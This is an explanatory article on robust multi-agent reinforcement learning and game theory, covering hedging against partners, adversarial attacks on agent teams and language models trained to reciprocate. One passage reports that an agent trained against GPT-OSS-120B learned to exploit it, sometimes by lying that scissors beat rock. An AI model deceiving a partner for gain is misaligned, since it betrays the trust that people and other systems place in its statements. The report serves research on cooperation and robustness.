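The moderate hedge is best when the probability is between about 6% and 44%. A rough estimate of the probability is therefore enough, but the designer needs scores measured under disturbances like those the team will face.

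The attack budget doesn't have to be exactly right either. On the map 2s3z, Yuan and colleagues trained ROMANCE for eight attacks per battle and tested it with other numbers of attacks.

| Attacks in the test | Ordinary QMIX | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.2 | 72.7 | 81.7 | 89.9 |
| 8 | 26.7 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 38.0 | 42.5 | 66.7 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 41.5 |

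ROMANCE's win rate halves when the number of attacks rises from 8 to 14, but it still leads ordinary training by almost 39 points. RAP is ahead of RARL at 8 attacks and behind it at 14, but the margins of error are wide enough that either difference could be due to chance.

### Why there is no single ranking

The attacks differ much more between papers than they do within this table. ROMANCE's attackers force a few bad actions per battle, while the saboteurs in the Bayesian and MIR3 tests control an agent throughout. In the 2025 empirical study, an action attack on a single agent has a weight of only 0.2, and the agent's own policy has the remaining 0.8. ROMANCE also builds on QMIX, while the Bayesian method builds on MAPPO. ROMANCE's 83% win rate therefore can't be compared directly with the Bayesian method's 25.45% lead.

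The journal version of *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* compares MIR3 directly with the Bayesian method in the quadrotor swarm and reports that MIR3 is more robust. That ranking might not hold in tasks like the matching game, where agents need to react to their partner's behaviour. According to the preprint, MIR3 may also be less effective than training against an explicit adversary when a team faces only one or very few threats.

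## When hedging against a partner raises payoffs

In the Stag Hunt, hedging makes a hunter less willing to cooperate because cooperating is the risky action. In games where the risky action is to leave the work to a partner, hedging can lead everyone to contribute more.

### Hedging around the others' actual play

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, study players who are unsure of each other's behaviour, not of the environment. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one against the worst behaviour within a radius $\rho$ of what the others do in that same equilibrium:

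$$p_i\in\arg\max_{p}\ \min_{\sigma\in\mathcal B_\rho(p_{-i})}U_i(p,\sigma)\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

At radius zero, this is a Nash equilibrium. When the radius is large enough to include every possible strategy, each player plays maximin. In a two-player zero-sum game, Nash equilibrium and maximin strategies coincide, so the radius makes no difference.

The radius limits how much probability the other agents may shift between actions, weighted by how different the designer considers those actions. With two actions, this measure is the total-variation distance. Lanzetti and colleagues avoid the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rules out actions that the other agents never take in equilibrium.

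The main example is a self-driving car approaching a family at the kerb. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium the car keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. Under maximin play, the car stops and the family waits. At radii between 0.11 and 0.65, the only strategically robust equilibrium is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. Slowing down lowers the car's payoff slightly if the family waits, but it has a higher average payoff than keeping speed even if only 3% of pedestrians cross. From a radius of 0.66, the only strategically robust equilibrium is for the car to stop and the family to wait.

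### When the safe action is to contribute

Hedging can increase cooperation in a free-rider game. Two players each decide whether to contribute to something they both value at 1. One contribution is enough to provide it, and contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.4.

| | Partner contributes | Partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| Don't contribute | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

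Contributing is safe because it always earns 0.6. Not contributing earns $q$ on average, where $q$ is the probability that the partner contributes, so an ordinary player free-rides when $q$ is above 0.6. A player with radius $\rho$ plans as if this probability were $q-\rho$, so it free-rides only when $q$ is above $0.6+\rho$. Hedging raises the threshold for free-riding here, just as it raised the threshold for cooperating in the Stag Hunt.

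In the symmetric equilibrium, both players contribute with probability $p=0.6+\rho$, and each earns

$$0.6p+(1-p)p=p(1.6-p).$$

The payoff is 0.60 without hedging and 0.64 at radius 0.2. By radius 0.4 it is back to 0.60, because both players always contribute and one contribution is wasted.

But the game also has two unequal Nash equilibria, in which one player contributes and the other free-rides. Their payoffs total 1.6, while the total in the symmetric equilibrium, where both players randomise, never exceeds 1.28. Hedging doesn't affect the unequal equilibria until the radius exceeds 0.4, when both players contribute and the total falls to 1.2. Hedging therefore raises both players' payoffs only relative to the symmetric equilibrium. That comparison is fair for two copies of one policy that can't tell which of them should contribute. Two agents that learn separately might settle into an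 unequal equilibrium, and a strong hedge would then reduce their total payoff by a quarter.

In the Stag Hunt, hedging with a radius of 0.1 raises cooperation at the mixed equilibrium from 70% to 80% and the payoff from 2 to 2.8. However, learners move away from that equilibrium, so they wouldn't keep the higher payoff.

### A gain that disappears at a larger radius

In another of Lanzetti and colleagues' games, a worker chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The worker's payoff comes first.

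| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

The game has only one Nash equilibrium, which is mixed, so the comparison doesn't depend on which equilibrium is chosen. Solving for the robust equilibria gives these results.

| Radius | Worker works | Employer inspects | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 | −2.5 |
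| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 5.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Above 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

In an inspection game, a worker who hedges against the employer expects more inspections than actually happen, so fewer are needed to discourage shirking. If the employer also hedges, it expects more shirking and will skip inspections only if the worker is more reliable. Lanzetti and colleagues report that both gain when the radius of the ambiguity set is between 0 and 0.5. Just above 0.5, the employer starts inspecting a worker who never shirks, and its payoff drops from 5 to 0.

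Lanzetti and colleagues call the joint gain "coordination via robustification". They also find it in a two-driver traffic game, where hedging shortens both drivers' travel times in the worst equilibrium. The same game has an equilibrium in which the drivers take different routes and each has a travel time of only 14, so hedging mostly limits the damage when they fail to coordinate. The researchers computed the equilibria in all these games with a solver, so their results don't show that learning agents would reach them.

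### Hedging firms and their rivals

The effect is easiest to explain when firms choose how much to produce. Lanzetti and colleagues show that when two firms compete in one market, hedging against a rival's overproduction changes a firm's choices in the same way as a higher production cost. Both firms therefore produce less, and the price rises.

Suppose each firm earns $12-a_1-a_2$ per unit, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two firms' outputs. Without a hedge, each produces 4 units and earns 16. With a radius of 3 units, each produces 3 and earns 18, the most that two equal firms can get. At radius 6 each earns 16 again, and at radius 9 each earns only 10. The firms gain at their customers' expense, since the price is 2 higher at radius 3 than without a hedge.

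The gain also requires both firms to hedge. If only one uses a radius of 3, it cuts its output to 2 while its rival expands to 5.

| | Rival hedges | Rival doesn't hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 18, 18 | 10, 25 |
| Don't hedge | 25, 10 | 16, 16 |

Choosing whether to hedge is now a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm earns more by not hedging, whatever its rival does, but both earn less if neither hedges than if both do. A designer who controls only one firm can't obtain the joint gain by making it hedge.

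### Easier equilibria aren't more cooperative

Hedging might still be useful if it made equilibria easier to compute. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that strategically robust equilibria are no harder to compute than Nash equilibria, but there is no known efficient method for computing Nash equilibria in general.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, get further by combining risk aversion with bounded rationality. A boundedly rational player favours better actions without always choosing the best one. In their model, a risk-averse player imagines an adversary that can change the partner's strategy but incurs a penalty for departing from what the partner actually does. The parameter $\tau$ measures risk aversion, and a larger $\tau$ lowers this penalty. The parameter $\epsilon$ measures how random the player's choices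 are.

Their proof treats each imagined adversary as an extra player. A player and its adversary want opposite things, so the game's payoffs cancel when their losses are added. The two real players are then linked only through the price of departing from the partner's strategy, which doesn't depend on the payoffs. If the players' choices are random enough to offset this link, simple learning methods find a coarse correlated equilibrium of the enlarged game, and the average strategies in it form an equilibrium between the real players. With a Kullback–Leibler price and one common way of smoothing choices, the log barrier, the condition works out as

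$$\epsilon_1\tau_1\,\epsilon_2\tau_2\ \ge\ 1.$$

Risk aversion alone isn't enough.

The condition doesn't involve payoffs, so it can't favour cooperative outcomes. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting yields between 1 and 2 more than cooperating against any partner, real or imagined. If all four parameters equal 1, the condition holds, and each player cooperates between 29% and 38% of the time, but only because its choices are partly random.

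Mazumdar and colleagues show that suitable parameters reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. These games were variants of matching pennies, where the players' interests conflict, so the result is weak evidence about cooperation. They also tested two agents in a grid world with a cliff, where the agents were more likely to slip when close together. Under one parameter setting, an agent gave up its own goal to keep away from the other.

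### Conditional cooperation

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma lets a player respond to exploitation. Permanent defection is the maximin policy because it guarantees 1 point per round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The table shows a player's total over ten rounds.

| Policy | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates | Worst case |
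|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat guarantees 9 points, one fewer than the maximin strategy, but scores 16 more with another conditional cooperator. No sequence of moves by the partner can push its score below that guarantee, because tit-for-tat gets 5 points whenever the partner returns to cooperation after defecting.

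The partner must also care about later rounds. If play continues indefinitely, cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat when the next round counts for at least two thirds as much as the current one. In a game with a known end, the partner does best to defect in the last round, which leaves tit-for-tat with 27 points instead of 30. A single accidental defection also lowers payoffs, because two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

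### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models learn this kind of strategy. They first trained models from several families to maximise their own rewards in three repeated games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with neutrally labelled actions. The models became greedy in all three, even where they had started more cooperative.

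They then used Advantage Alignment, a method that makes an agent's treatment of its partner depend on how well the agent has been doing. An advantage is how much better a result is than expected. If $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two agents' advantages in round $t$, agent 1 learns from

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts older rounds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. Suppose an action costs agent 1 one point and gives its partner three, and let $\beta\gamma=0.5$. If agent 1's recent advantages sum to 2, the signal is $-1+3=2$, so it learns to help. If they sum to −2, the signal is −4, and it learns to stop helping. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished agent doesn't.

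The most demanding game was Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values them more, so the players must exchange messages to find out. Honest players who give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points per round. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

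| Training | With a copy of itself | With a greedy partner | Greedy partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the summed reward produces excellent partners that are easy to exploit. With a greedy partner, an agent trained with Advantage Alignment scores 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would. With a copy of itself, it obtains about 63% of the possible gain on average. This average includes two of the eight runs that ended in greedy play, so the successful runs did better. If every partner is either greedy or trained with Advantage Alignment, these averages imply that Advantage Alignment scores higher than greedy play until about 90% of partners are greedy.

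Piche and colleagues also froze the finished agents and trained new ones to earn as much as possible against them. The new agents learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B ran with low reasoning effort and dates from 2025, so newer models may be harder to fool.

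These tests don't provide a worst-case guarantee, and the method isn't yet reliable. The successful runs all used one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and all three attempts to train a model from another family with the same settings failed.

### Cooperating without seeing the partner's reward

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, remove the need to know the partner's rewards during training. Their agent predicts how its partner will reply to each of its actions, then uses its own value function to estimate what the partner will get:

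$$Q^C_i(s,a_i,a_j)=Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)+\alpha\,Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i).$$

Here $\hat a_j$ is the predicted reply to $a_i$. The last term swaps the roles of the agent and its partner. The swap works if both have the same actions and broadly similar incentives, even when their exact payoffs differ. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign gives a second policy, under which the agent tries to hurt its partner.

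The cooperative policy is easy to exploit. In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5, and the other payoffs are as before. With $\alpha=1$ and a partner who will defect, cooperating is worth $0+4=4$ to the agent and defecting is worth $1+1=2$, so the agent keeps cooperating. Against PPO, it earned 0.7 points per round while PPO earned 3.7.

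Morri and colleagues therefore let the agent switch between the two policies. It keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would do. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. They tested agents trained in advance and agents that learned both policies while playing against PPO. The table shows the two players' combined reward per round. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and both receive the lower number, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other.

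| Game | Best possible | PPO with itself | PPO with trained agent | PPO with learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

A combined reward of almost 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is possible only if both players nearly always cooperate, so the agent isn't getting PPO to cooperate by letting PPO exploit it.

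Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, where apples grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Two PPO agents earned 14 in total. PPO earned 18 with an agent that always cooperated and 16 with one that switched. These differences are small relative to the variation between the five runs. Switching may have earned less than always cooperating because the switching agent punished its partner by disabling it for several rounds, during which the partner couldn't clean.

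### What decides whether hedging helps

In a single round, hedging favours the action whose payoff depends less on the partner. The table shows how much each action's average payoff falls if the partner cooperates 10 percentage points less often. The Prisoner's Dilemma here is the version in which exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of 5.

| Game | Loss from cooperating | Loss from not cooperating | Effect of a hedge |
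|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1.0 | 0 | Less cooperation |
| Free-rider game | 0 | 0.1 | More cooperation |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.3 | 0.4 | None, since defecting stays better |

More cooperation doesn't always raise payoffs. In the free-rider game, for example, the second contribution is wasted. A designer therefore has to check both which action is safe and whether the group benefits when everyone takes it.

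If a partner can profit from an agent's caution or generosity, the agent also needs a way to respond. The firm that hedged alone could not respond in a single round, and lost 6 points to its rival. If the two firms met repeatedly, it could keep its output at 3 as long as the rival did the same, and return to 4 if the rival expanded.

A threat of punishment works only on a partner who wants to avoid it. Teammates who share a reward can't profit by exploiting each other, so punishing one for a mistake only lowers the whole team's return. A compromised teammate trying to lower that return has no reason to stop when the others retaliate, because retaliation lowers it further.
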